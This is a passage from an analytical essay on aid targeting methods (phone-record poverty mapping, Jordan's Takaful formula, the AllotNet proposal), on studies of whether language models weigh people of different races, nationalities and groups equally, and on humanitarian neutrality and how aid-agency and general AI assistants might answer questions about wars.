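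The charity GiveDirectly ran the rural programme with the government, and it paid out from November 2020 to August 2021. Researchers have since tried the method elsewhere. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports a study in Afghanistan that used phone records to find households a government programme had classed as ultra-poor. The study measured how likely each method was to rank a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen other household, so guessing would score 0.5. The phone model scored 0.68, a list of household assets 0.73, and measured consumption 0.71. Even measured consumption scored only 0.71, which suggests that the programme's definition of ultra-poverty only partly matches low household spending. In Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone records with a proxy means test and with villagers' own nominations. The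 proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective for programmes that have to screen very large numbers of households.

### Registration records in Lebanon

Aid agencies working with refugees can also use data from their own files. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) examines a formula for allocating cash to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Like a proxy means test, the formula was fitted to a sample survey, but it predicted a household's spending from records the agencies already held, so nobody had to visit every family. It was about as accurate as a short proxy means test that would have needed such visits.

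That is a real saving for an agency short of money, and it spares refugees another round of questions. But it also makes a family's chances of getting aid depend on how complete and current its file is. The formula can't score a family that never registered, and it scores a family on outdated information if a husband has died or a daughter has fallen ill since registration and nobody has updated the record.

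### Takaful in Jordan

Takaful is a Jordanian government programme, launched in 2019 with World Bank support. It serves citizens rather than refugees, so the humanitarian principles do not bind it. It is still relevant because it uses the same kind of formula on a large scale, and because rejected applicants have described what happened to them. Human Rights Watch carried out 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied.

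The National Aid Fund, the agency in charge, first checks whether a household meets criteria such as being headed by a Jordanian citizen and living below the official poverty line. It then ranks the eligible households with a formula of 57 indicators, using records from 37 government agencies and the applicants' own answers. Starting with the poorest, it pays households 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month until the program is full.

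Human Rights Watch found that several indicators could misrepresent how poor a household was. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of comfort, but poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances, which raise their electricity use. Owning a car also counts against a household, but people in the village of al-Burbaita use old cars to fetch water. One resident there had put six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name so that the neighbours could apply. Applicants also said the online form rejected anyone whose expenses exceeded their income, which is normal for a family in debt. Ten of them admitted to changing their figures to get past the error message, so the ranking was based partly on false information.

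The formula counts only Jordanians as household members. Jordanian women can seldom pass their citizenship to their children, so it treats a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. That lowers her ranking and, if she is selected, limits her to the minimum payment. The formula also gives extra weight to households headed by women because they tend to be poorer. An aid agency bound by impartiality could defend that extra weight as a distinction based on need, but not the exclusion of the children, since nationality comes first on the ICRC's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination.

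The National Aid Fund replied that no single indicator excludes anyone, apart from owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It also disputed the account of the form. It said that expenses may exceed income by about 20 percent, a limit it set after an audit found applicants reporting high expenses and no income. It declined to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it called "constantly changing". The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. According to a description the government supplied, a simulation by the Bank's team showed that the method approximates households' poverty well.

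These positions are partly compatible, because a formula can be right on average and still be wrong about the people in al-Burbaita. Interviews with people who were mostly looking for help show how errors arise but not how common they are, and a simulation on survey data can't show what applicants do when a form rejects accurate answers. The evidence still missing is a measure of exclusion error among real applicants, which Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish.

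Much of the exclusion came from a shortage of places rather than from the formula. In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have missed out even under a perfect ranking. This is why Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking households and pay benefits to everyone in broad categories, such as children and older people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost less than 1 percent of GDP in its first year and slightly over 2 percent by 2035. A government can at least consider this because it can raise taxes, but an aid agency with 400 places can't. If the agency gave those places to the first 400 households with a small child, it would avoid the errors of a formula, but it would no longer be trying to identify who needs help most.

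The Bank told Human Rights Watch that it expected to disclose the results of an evaluation of the formula in July 2023. *Technology and Human Rights* (2024), from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, still described Takaful as an automated programme making monthly payments in February 2024. It also listed similar World Bank-funded programmes in Mauritania, Morocco, Iraq and elsewhere.

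### AllotNet and the judgement of many cultures

These methods all predict poverty, but they do not determine who should come first among people who are poor in different ways. Whoever chooses the prediction target decides that, usually without saying so. In a paper published in November 2026, Nowak argues that this choice should be explicit. Nowak accepts that software will rank households, because shrinking budgets leave no way to do it manually at scale, but sees two dangers. Software designed to maximise cost-effectiveness may treat the most vulnerable as not worth helping, and people tend to favour their own group with or without a machine. Nowak argues that any rule written in code should reflect the judgement of many cultures, not the preference of whoever wrote it. Under Nowak's proposal, the software may queue households for a person to review but may not reject anyone.

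The judgements are to come from Allot, an online study in six languages. Each participant works through 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. The designers have scored every option on seven criteria drawn from theories of distributive justice. A model, AllotNet, then uses people's choices to estimate how much weight they place on each criterion.

It does this with a standard tool from economics. Each option gets a utility *u*, the weighted sum of its scores. The probability that a person chooses an option is its exp(*u*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over all the options. If the choice is between a family with a utility of 1 and another with a utility of 0, the model predicts that about 73 percent of people will choose the first. Training adjusts the weights to match the predicted choices to the real ones as closely as possible.

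AllotNet blends eight sets of weights according to information about the participant, such as language and country. This keeps disagreements between participants visible. If half the world would rank families by hunger alone and the other half by the number of children, a single set of weights would produce a rule somewhere in between that nobody holds.

Almost no real answers exist yet. The study had collected 206 responses from 12 people trying out the software, and Nowak set them aside. Nowak instead simulated a population with moral views specified in advance, including some deliberate prejudices, and generated about 104 million responses from it. The model was not given these views, but it recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria, sorted the simulated people into their moral types fairly well, and traced the planted favouritism towards people's own group to one of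 its eight sets of weights. The results passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had set beforehand.

Testing the model on invented people first was sensible, because a model that can't recover planted views shouldn't be used to report what real people think. A model that can locate a prejudice also gives its users a chance to switch it off. But the test was easy, because the invented people combined the criteria by simple addition, exactly as the model assumes, and came in eight types to match its eight sets of weights. Nowak says that none of the results is a finding about people. Real people may reason in ways that no weighted sum describes. There will also be far fewer of them, and Nowak expects to need a simpler statistical model as a comparison in the real study.

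In the simulation, many of the households in greatest need received no aid, which matters for impartiality. AllotNet scores each household's need, and a separate planner then spends the budget on the aid packages that meet the most need per dollar. Of the 1,000 simulated households with the highest need scores, only 384 received anything. The rest were slightly worse off than the ones served, but their basic needs cost about one and a half times as much to meet, mainly because the families were larger. One household with almost nothing to live on got no help because its basket of basic needs cost $272 a month, while another that was 6 percent short of its basket got a $40 package.

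This pattern is very close to the cold cost-effectiveness that the paper warns against. Nowak reports it openly and says a programme that found it unacceptable would need an explicit equity constraint. A reviewer might catch it, but only if they knew that the queue ranks by cost-effectiveness rather than need. An agency that took "the most urgent first" literally would have to rank by the need score and accept that its money reaches fewer families.

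It is also unclear whether impartiality calls for following the judgement of many cultures. The principle requires an agency to allocate aid by need, whatever the public thinks, and a large majority in every country could favour a rule that violates it. AllotNet's operational setting switches off the weights for particular groups, which removes the most obvious conflict with impartiality. The seven criteria are secret until August 2030, because participants who knew them might answer differently, and no agency can check before then whether all seven concern need.

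The cultures in the study may not include people waiting for aid, either. According to its ethics application, the study will recruit no vulnerable populations, which probably rules out most people who live on aid. This protects them from a distressing questionnaire, but it also leaves people outside the crisis with the power DuBois and Healy object to, the power to define which needs count.

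## Whether language models weigh people equally

An agency can publish the weights in its targeting formula, although Jordan's National Aid Fund chose not to. Nobody can publish a similar list of how much each factor counts in a language model's choices. Suppose the aid agency in the invented town has 40 beds, and a caseworker pastes 60 intake notes into a language model and asks for the 40 most urgent cases. The model returns a list with a one-sentence justification for each name. Every justification may mention need, but the caseworker can't tell whether the model would have chosen the same cases if some of the names had come from the other community.

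Researchers can change the names in a question and ask it again, and they have found several failures this way. A model may give different priority to people in equal need. It may affirm a right for one people but hedge about the same right for another. Or it may know less about some people and so misjudge what they need. None of these failures amounts to taking a side in a war, and a model can have one without the others.

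### Different priority for equal need

The experiment closest to aid work is *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The requests were written by hand to resemble American crowdfunding appeals, and only the applicant's name signalled race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests against each other, and divided $10,000 among the applicants.

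The direction of the bias depended on the task. When rating single requests, the models favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over white ones by 0.05 to 0.09 points. When ranking requests side by side, they placed Asian applicants an average of 0.067 places behind white ones and showed no difference for Black applicants. These effects are tiny, but an auditor who used only one of the tasks would have missed the bias in the other direction.

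Nearly every model divided the money equally when the applicants' requests were identical except for the names. When each applicant also had a different story, which made the comparison less obvious, most of these splits became unequal.

| | Only the names differ | Names and stories differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits when race varies (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
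| Equal splits when gender varies (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

If four people share $10,000 equally, each gets $2,500, so the larger racial gap is about 5 percent of a share. Part of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averages the absolute size of each model's gap. Random variation can only raise that average, and using different stories adds variation. Even so, a test that changed only the name would have found no bias in most of these models.

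The cause of the hardship mattered far more than the applicant's name. In two versions of a rent request, the applicant faced eviction after either being laid off following months of weak sales or being fired for missing shifts because of drinking. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had made a poor choice, such as quitting a job, who in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism. In that last group, those who had started to address the problem got $795 more than those who had not.

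Lukk scores models on how well they match public attitudes to who deserves help, but warns against treating a high score as a sign of fairness. Under impartiality, a high score is a failure, because the eviction is the same in both versions. A file in the caseworker's pile might similarly note that a man was wounded while looting, or that a family had ignored an evacuation order.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found something close to the opposite. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on cases adapted from earlier studies of people. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The kidney can go to either patient or be assigned at random. People gave it to the patient without that history 67.6 percent of the time. Models did so 9.4 percent of the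 time with reasoning and 24.7 percent without it, and most of their other answers assigned the kidney at random.

In a related set of cases, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human rating of 4.42. But they rated allocating the kidney on that ground as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues also reworded the random option, for example as flipping a coin, and the preference remained.

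A lottery between two people in equal need is consistent with impartiality, so most of these models came closer to the principle than the people did. Among the exceptions, Llama-4-Scout almost always chose the patient without the history. Claude Haiku, with reasoning off, left every kidney and lung cancer case to chance but favoured the non-smoker in 85 percent of hip replacement cases. Smoking complicates recovery from hip surgery, so there is a medical reason to consider it, but few other models shifted as much towards the non-smoker.

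Blame influenced Lukk's models much more than the models in the kidney study, and the reason is unclear, since both sets come largely from the same companies. The difference does not seem to arise because the kidney cases make the comparison obvious, since Lukk's models divided the money unequally even when the requests differed only in the cause of the hardship. The kidney scenarios offer a lottery as an explicit option, and they concern a type of decision that medical ethicists have written about at length. Either feature could explain the difference, but neither study separates their effects.

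Models also use nationality as a stand-in for need. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) compared otherwise identical requests for academic resources from people in different regions. Two smaller models favoured the person from the richer countries of the Global North, Gemma in 85 percent of cases and Llama in 70 percent. Other models tended to favour the person from the Global South, citing need. The requests contained no evidence that either person needed more, so these models were judging individuals by their region's average, though that may be a defensible way to break a tie. Claude declined to choose in 3.3 percent of prompts on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory, but it chose by nationality in the vast majority of the others.

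An older experiment shows how much the assigned role matters. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration officer choosing between applicants in 10,000 pairs. With GPT-4, fleeing persecution raised an applicant's chances, but a job offer raised them much more. The model also rejected almost everyone who had once entered the country without authorisation, as many refugees have. The prompt asked which case was "better for admission", so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have ranked the same people by need.

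### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known claim about unequal treatment comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred the ratio from GPT-4o's choices instead of asking for it directly. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each outcome won. Then they fitted a score to every outcome, much as AllotNet does with people's choices. In their version, each outcome's score varies around a mean μ with a variance σ². The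 probability that outcome *x* beats outcome *y* is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are one combined standard deviation apart, *x* wins about 84 percent of the time.

For each country they then fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the scores for different numbers of lives *N*. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give the same score. If both curves have the same slope *a*, that ratio, *N*₂/*N*₁, is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂) / *a*).

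Dividing by the slope *a* makes the ratio very sensitive to small values of *a*. If the two countries' curves are 0.5 apart, one life in the first country is worth 2.7 in the second when the slope is 0.5, but about 12 when the slope is 0.2. A low slope means that the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved. A ratio of ten to one can therefore come from either a strong preference between nationalities or a mild preference combined with near-indifference to numbers.

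The wording is also ambiguous. Models are asked which of two states of the world is preferable, but they are not told that the people in the other option will die. A model could therefore be choosing which of two pieces of news it prefers rather than deciding whom to save.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the presentation of the questions changed the scores. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered punctuation and labels, rephrased the question, and placed it inside long software logs. The scores correlated highly across all versions. Among the largest models, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) appeared less than 1 percent of the time. The answers were therefore not random, but scores across a wide range of outcomes can correlate highly even when the ratio between two particular countries changes a lot.

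Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the country result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, once on a four-point scale that forced a preference and once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair.

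Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced-choice format. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that the same model may deny any preference when asked outright. Lukk's results give this some support, because models that split money equally in an obvious comparison stopped doing so in a less obvious one. A neutral answer to a direct question about the value of lives is therefore weak evidence that a model treats people equally elsewhere. Forced answers are also weak evidence of a preference, since an indifferent model still has to choose an option.

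In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in which a question appeared instead of the answer scale. They gave five models the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions. The broad order of values held across tasks, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

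In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty, culture and life expectancy. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global North when asked the bare question and further towards the Global South when writing the video script. Most tests use the bare question, so they measure each model near one end of its range. It seems reasonable to accept that GPT-4o's forced choices between nationalities followed a pattern, but to disregard the ten-to-one figure.

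### The same right for different peoples

If the woman who fled asks the agency's chatbot whether people like her have a right to go home, she could get a worse answer than someone from another country would, even though nobody is ranking her against anyone else.

Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*. They turned civil and political rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, such as whether a given people should have the right to seek asylum. They asked seven models about 194 nationalities and 11 stateless peoples, such as the Kurds and the Rohingya. Each model answered 4,738 prompts in its own words. Two models, one of them among the seven tested, then judged whether each answer amounted to a yes and whether it hedged by raising an opposing view. An answer that mentioned an objection only to refute it did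 not count as hedging.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6 percent of the groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7 percent, and the other five models for 2.4 to 7.8 percent. One model plainly affirmed the right of a persecuted religious minority to return home, but when asked about people from another country, it gave arguments against their return, including national security. No model hedged about slavery or torture. Models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and they clearly affirmed the right to return least often. Answers about property, protest and displacement were also among the weakest, and displaced people are likely to ask about several of these topics.

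Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. Three of the four results narrowly pass the usual threshold for significance, while the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro passes it by a wide margin. The groups that fared worst got hedged answers to up to 6 of the 23 basic questions, but the numbers for any single group are too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers added the words "given their history", hedging became more common and depended on the group in all seven models.

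Their explanation is less secure. They say a group's identity predicts these answers much better than whether it is stateless or in a conflict, because Cramér's V, a measure of association, is above 0.2 for identity and mostly below 0.1 for the other traits. But Cramér's V rises with the number of categories. With 205 groups and 4,738 answers, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for a simple split between stateless and other groups. Statelessness reached 0.12 for one of Claude Sonnet 4's measures, so it may matter more than the comparison suggests.

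Mentioning an emergency in the prompt can weaken a model's support for rights in general, whichever group is involved. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested 11 models and found that most seldom endorsed limits on rights in normal circumstances. They did so more often when the prompt cited civil unrest, and more often still when it cited a natural disaster. An aid agency's system prompt would naturally describe an emergency, so it could have the same effect. No model differed significantly from human judgements when answering on a fixed scale, but nine of the eleven did in open-ended answers, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more often than people do.

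### Knowing less about some people

A model can rank everyone equally and still serve some people worse because it represents their lives inaccurately. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked four models to predict how appropriate people in 90 societies would find various behaviours, and compared the predictions with survey results. Every model underestimated how much societies differ. Changing the wording, or prompting in Arabic instead of English, did not fix this. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers resembled their predictions for the United States.

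Language makes a difference too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used moral dilemmas that native speakers of several languages had answered, and found that models predicted people's choices most accurately in English. In this kind of error, the agency's chatbot might mistake a polite refusal for consent, or a description of distress for a complaint about the food. If such errors fall mainly on one community, that community gets worse help, even though nobody has discriminated in the ordinary sense.

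### Where the differences come from

Maria Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, argued on the ICRC's blog in August 2025 that unequal treatment starts with training data made for other purposes. Satellite images, phone records and social media posts come mostly from places with cameras, connections and donor-funded projects. A model trained on them may learn to associate urgency with visibility, and so favour people who were already getting attention. The data can also reflect the account that a government or a party to the conflict wants to promote.

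The studies of norms and languages fit this account well, as does the phone model in Togo, which worked better in some regions than in others. A finding by Javed and colleagues may also support it. Mistral-7B, the smallest model they tested, was least likely to include a plain "yes" for peoples of places such as Nauru, Eritrea, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These places have little in common except small populations or little presence in English text. However, the absence of one word is a crude measure.

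Visibility does not explain which people models prioritise, because models do not consistently favour rich, well-documented countries. The smaller models in *Need or Reputation?* did, but GPT-4o's forced choices put American lives near the bottom, and Trhlik and colleagues found that Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South on subjective questions. Haas's point about politicised sources explains hedging about a famous dispute better than a lack of data does, since a model may have read a great deal about the dispute from both sides.

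The later rounds of training, in which developers reward preferred answers, probably account for much of the rest. Lukk's models split money equally when people differed only in race or gender, but almost never when they differed only in blame, as one would expect if developers had trained the models to disregard race and gender but not blame. Javed and colleagues suggest that hedging may be a side effect of rewarding answers that many different raters consider harmless.

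Hosseini and colleagues think such training cannot fully explain the preference for lotteries, partly because reasoning widened the gap between judgement and allocation. That argument is not decisive, because developers also train the reasoning. All of these explanations are inferred from the models' behaviour. As Lukk notes, researchers would need a model whose training data and later training are both public to separate the causes.

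People are not inherently better than models at identifying need, as Haas also notes. In the kidney cases, for example, most people penalised a patient whose need was equal. An agency that replaced the model with a tired caseworker would not necessarily get a fairer list.

### What a forced choice can show

Critics of forced-choice experiments say that a sensible assistant would decline to choose between lives. This is a good objection for a chatbot that answers questions, because a forced choice does not show how the chatbot will direct someone to a clinic or whether it will hedge about the right to return. To learn that, researchers have to read its answers to open-ended questions.

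The objection is weaker for a model that sorts people. The caseworker with 40 beds and 60 notes has no neutral option to offer, because a list that stops at 40 is a forced choice. If the model breaks ties by nationality, or by who seems to blame for their own trouble, that will affect who gets a bed near the cut-off. It would make no difference for most pairs of families, because one is plainly worse off than the other, but over thousands of close cases it could move a lot of aid from one community to another.

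Even there, a forced choice is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because it varies one trait and holds everything else equal. Real notes differ in length, detail and seriousness, and the model also receives the agency's instructions. The results of Trhlik and colleagues suggest that those instructions alone could change the ranking. Developers have also released newer models since these experiments, so the older results may not carry over.

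These findings also may not apply to the groups caught up in a crisis. Lukk used American names and English requests, and Hosseini and colleagues compared their models with mostly Western participants. A model that has learned to be careful with names that suggest a Black or a white American may not have learned the same care with names that mark a person as Dinka or Nuer, two peoples on opposing sides of South Sudan's civil war. The model might not recognise the difference between Dinka and Nuer names, which would protect both groups, or it might have learned it from news reports about the fighting.

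## Neutrality and whether a model should have it

A model that ranked Dinka and Nuer families purely by need could still say, when asked, that one side was to blame for the war. It would be impartial in its ranking but not neutral. In *Interview with Nils Melzer*, Melzer, then the ICRC's director of law and policy, says neutrality prohibits both taking sides in hostilities and engaging in controversies.

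An agency that lends an army three trucks for a night breaks the rule on hostilities, even if it expresses no opinion. Calling the army's cause just would break the rule on controversies, whether or not any soldier gained from it. That rule still permits some public statements. In *The ICRC's approach to peace*, Eva Svoboda of the ICRC explains that a neutral organisation may call for peace but may not say how the parties should settle a particular conflict.

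### What neutrality does not require

Impartiality concerns the people who need help, while neutrality concerns the parties fighting. Olivier Ray writes in the ICRC's *Principles under pressure* (2024) that under the principles there are no "guilty victims" who forfeit aid by belonging to the wrong side. A volunteer medic who openly wants one army to win, but treats the wounded from both in order of urgency, is impartial but not neutral. The reverse is true of an agency that never discusses politics and works only in the easiest towns to reach.

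Confidentiality is the ICRC's practice of raising violations privately with those responsible. *Humanitarian neutrality in contemporary armed conflict* (Melzer and Rushing, 2023) describes it as a working method that the ICRC can set aside, unlike neutrality. If private talks keep failing, the ICRC may confidentially share its concerns with other states that might have influence. It may then comment publicly on the quality of its dialogue with a party. As a last resort, it may publicly denounce violations of international humanitarian law.

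Neutrality does not require silence about crimes. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation speaks publicly when private dialogue has repeatedly failed, when violations are serious and continuing, or when publicity may directly help victims. The ICRC will not judge which side is right, but it can still accuse an army of breaking the law on how wars are fought, because that law applies to every party regardless of who started the war.

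Neutrality also does not require giving both sides equal space. A broadcaster might balance a debate by inviting a spokesman from each army, but an aid agency that did this would be spreading the propaganda of both. If one army has shelled nine clinics and the other has shelled one, someone who holds both to the same standard will report those numbers.

### The argument from access

The ICRC defends neutrality as a practical method, not as a moral stance. An agency can help people on all sides of a war only if every party trusts it enough to let it through, because armies and armed groups control the roads, prisons and checkpoints. A party will not trust an agency that has sided with its enemy, so the agency can't take sides.

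In *Taking action, not sides* (2022), Fiona Terry describes how Philippe Gaillard, who led the ICRC's team in Kigali during the Rwandan genocide, took an ambulance out every day to look for survivors. To get back to the hospital he had to pass militia roadblocks. At each one he sat down with the killers and spoke to them politely, and sometimes they let him through. Terry had once argued that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) should remove neutrality from its charter, but changed position after working for the ICRC in Myanmar and studying its practice in Sudan and Afghanistan.

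More recently, in May 2025, the parties to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo jointly asked the ICRC to act as an intermediary. The ICRC took 1,359 disarmed Congolese soldiers and their families from Goma to Kinshasa, nearly 2,000 kilometres across an active front line. Krähenbühl (2025), in *Sixty years on*, credits neutrality with the transfer of hostages and detainees between Israel and Gaza in October 2025. These cases show that enemies sometimes want a go-between that neither side considers hostile. But they come from the ICRC's own list of successes, so they can't show how often neutrality fails.

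### Objections to the argument

Hugo Slim, a former head of policy at the ICRC, argues that aid does not always need the consent of every party. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian resistance*, Slim describes groups in Ukraine, Myanmar, Syria and Tigray that rescue and feed people while openly supporting one side. These groups are already among the people they help, and Slim thinks they often reach them sooner than neutral agencies, which must wait for permission from regimes that distrust the agencies. Slim adds that humanitarian law does not require relief to be neutral, which fits Sharpe's reading of the treaties.

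Slim's argument rebuts the view that all aid must be neutral, but it does not show that partisan groups could replace the ICRC. A Ukrainian volunteer kitchen that can feed a Ukrainian town can't visit a Ukrainian prisoner in Russia. The ICRC has visited hundreds of prisoners of war on both sides, though not all of them, according to DT Next's *Why the world needs neutrals*.

The war in Ukraine also revived a moral objection to neutrality. Yuliia Chykolba, an aid podcast host, argues in Chykolba and Nissen's *Principled?* that neutrality is outdated and does not work in Ukraine. Terry's own earlier objection was that neutrality puts oppressors and victims on an equal footing and ratifies the law of the strongest. Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s said they needed weapons, and that food and medicine only let them "die in good health".

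Melzer replies that critics should ask the people the ICRC helps, such as a mother whose son is in prison, whether they would want it to condemn the captors if it then lost its chance of reaching the prisoner. This is a strong argument for neutrality for the prisoner's sake, but it doesn't apply to a group that works on one side of the front and has no prisoners to visit.

An agency may also be trusted and still be denied access. *Rethinking the role of humanitarian principles in armed conflict* (Barber and Bowden, 2023) describes how the Syrian government systematically kept agencies committed to the principles out of besieged areas. When governments do this, the UN and the ICRC have generally kept working in government-held areas. An agency in that position feeds only one side's population, even though it has not taken a side.

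An agency can lose access by insisting on neutrality. Israel planned to bar 37 aid organisations from Gaza and the West Bank starting in March 2026 because they would not hand over staff lists, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel aid groups barred from Gaza, West Bank* (2026). The organisations said the demand violated neutrality and independence. Fortune (2025) reported that Israel's stated purpose was to stop Hamas from exploiting aid. The Israeli High Court temporarily froze the order on 27 February, and MSF (2026) said a month later that it and 18 other organisations would continue their legal challenge.

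Trust also depends on more than neutrality. The ICRC's 2026 report *We Can Adapt to Anything, But Not to War* draws on research in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and Ukraine. It found no simple answer to whether funding cuts had eroded communities' trust in aid organisations, because this varied with the place and the organisation. It advises organisations to maintain trust through sustained engagement, transparent communication and concrete action. A community may judge an agency mainly by whether it turns up, while a commander at a checkpoint cares more about whose side it is on.

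The ICRC concedes that neutrality does not always work, but says that in its experience nothing works better. Despite these objections, the access argument still holds if it means that neutrality improves an agency's chances of crossing a front line but does not guarantee access.

### Speaking out

MSF's practice raises doubts about how much speech a party will tolerate. Its 1971 charter demanded strict neutrality and barred members from publicly judging events, forces or leaders who accepted their help, according to MSF's history of the charter (2022). MSF-CRASH, the organisation's research centre, says most of the founders thought they had to be silent to be able to work. By 1997 MSF had come to regard bearing witness as an "integral complement" to medical care, according to Alternatives Humanitaires' *Communiquer, témoigner, résister* (2025), but it kept neutrality in its charter.

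*Shut up and provide aid*, written by Roane for MSF Canada, argues that reporting what patients suffer in Gaza or Sudan does not mean choosing a military side. The ICRC could agree, since it also says that neutrality is not silence. The two organisations differ over how soon to speak publicly and how much they risk by doing so. Roane complains that critics have called MSF one-sided over Gaza, a charge the ICRC tries to avoid. But MSF works in more than 70 countries, so speaking out evidently does not destroy trust everywhere. Israel's ban on MSF does not settle the matter, because it covered 37 organisations and Israel's stated reason was that they refused to register staff.

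A party stops trusting an agency when it believes the agency has taken a side, whether or not the agency has. Terry admits that it is hard to ensure that an agency is seen as neutral, and that social media has made this harder.

### Which assistants have a reason to be neutral

The access argument applies in full to an aid agency's helpline assistant, because the agency can lose access over what its chatbot writes. A commander who sees a screenshot of a reply has no reason to care whether a person or a program wrote it. Unlike Gaillard, the chatbot can't see whom it is talking to. It may be answering a refugee, a journalist or an intelligence officer, so the agency has to assume that any reply could reach either army.

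A resistance group could also run a helpline. Its assistant would not need to be neutral, but it should still give the clinic's address to anyone who is hurt.

A company may offer a general assistant to people on both sides of a conflict, and perhaps to their armies, but the assistant doesn't need safe passage through checkpoints as an aid convoy does. A government might block it, but that risk gives the company a commercial reason to please governments rather than a humanitarian reason to be neutral. The company may not even lose users if the assistant takes sides. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. An assistant could therefore please both sides by telling each that it was right, whereas an aid agency that did this would be ruined as soon as the two sides compared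 answers.

A better reason for a general assistant to be neutral is its influence. Fisher and colleagues also cite studies in which politically biased models shaped users' opinions and decisions. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could shift opinion about a war further than an aid agency's press release could, and people should be able to decide for themselves whom to support. This is a reason for restraint about whose cause is just, but not for withholding facts, since people need them to decide.

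Even-handedness on political questions also has no bearing on the rule on hostilities. If a company's model helps an army fight, answering such questions even-handedly doesn't make it neutral in the humanitarian sense.

### Who started this war?

Four requests show how much the two kinds of assistant should differ. When someone asks who started the war, the rule on controversies applies directly. The ICRC declines to judge and chooses words that avoid the issue. Melzer's phrase "international armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine" is accurate but leaves out who attacked whom, while Slim writes of Russia's invasion.

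A helpline assistant can also keep its opinion of a war to itself. It can tell a woman who fled shelling that it is sorry about what happened to her family, and that the agency takes no position on the war because it has to reach people on both sides. That may still disappoint her, but it is better than a bare refusal. The assistant must not tell her that nobody knows who attacked, or that both sides are equally to blame, if that is false, because neutrality does not allow an agency to lie.

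A general assistant has less excuse for leaving out the attack. It should say whose forces crossed the border and when, if that is known, and separately address whether earlier events justified the attack. An answer that presents an established fact as one side's opinion is inaccurate, even if it sounds balanced.

### Was this strike a war crime?

Whether a strike was legal is a question about how a party fought, not why, so a neutral chatbot can answer it by applying the same standard to every army. But the answer can depend on what the attackers were aiming at, what they knew about civilians nearby, and how much military advantage they expected. The person asking and the chatbot seldom know these things.

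A helpline assistant can explain the law and tell witnesses where to report what they saw. It should not give a verdict on a strike, partly because the agency may be confronting the army about it in private. That restraint comes from confidentiality rather than neutrality, and agencies differ over confidentiality. *Our charter and principles* reserves MSF's right to speak out about extreme violence, so MSF could reasonably have its assistant pass on what its doctors have published about an attack.

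A general assistant has no private talks to protect. If investigators have published findings about a strike, it should report them, say who investigated, and mention any serious dispute about the evidence. Refusing would mislead the user by omission and help whichever army carried out the strike.

### Which road is safe, and who holds it?

The principle of humanity is the strongest reason to answer this question. The woman may need to know who holds a road because soldiers at one checkpoint are detaining men with her husband's surname. If the model tells her only that the road is open, he could be killed.

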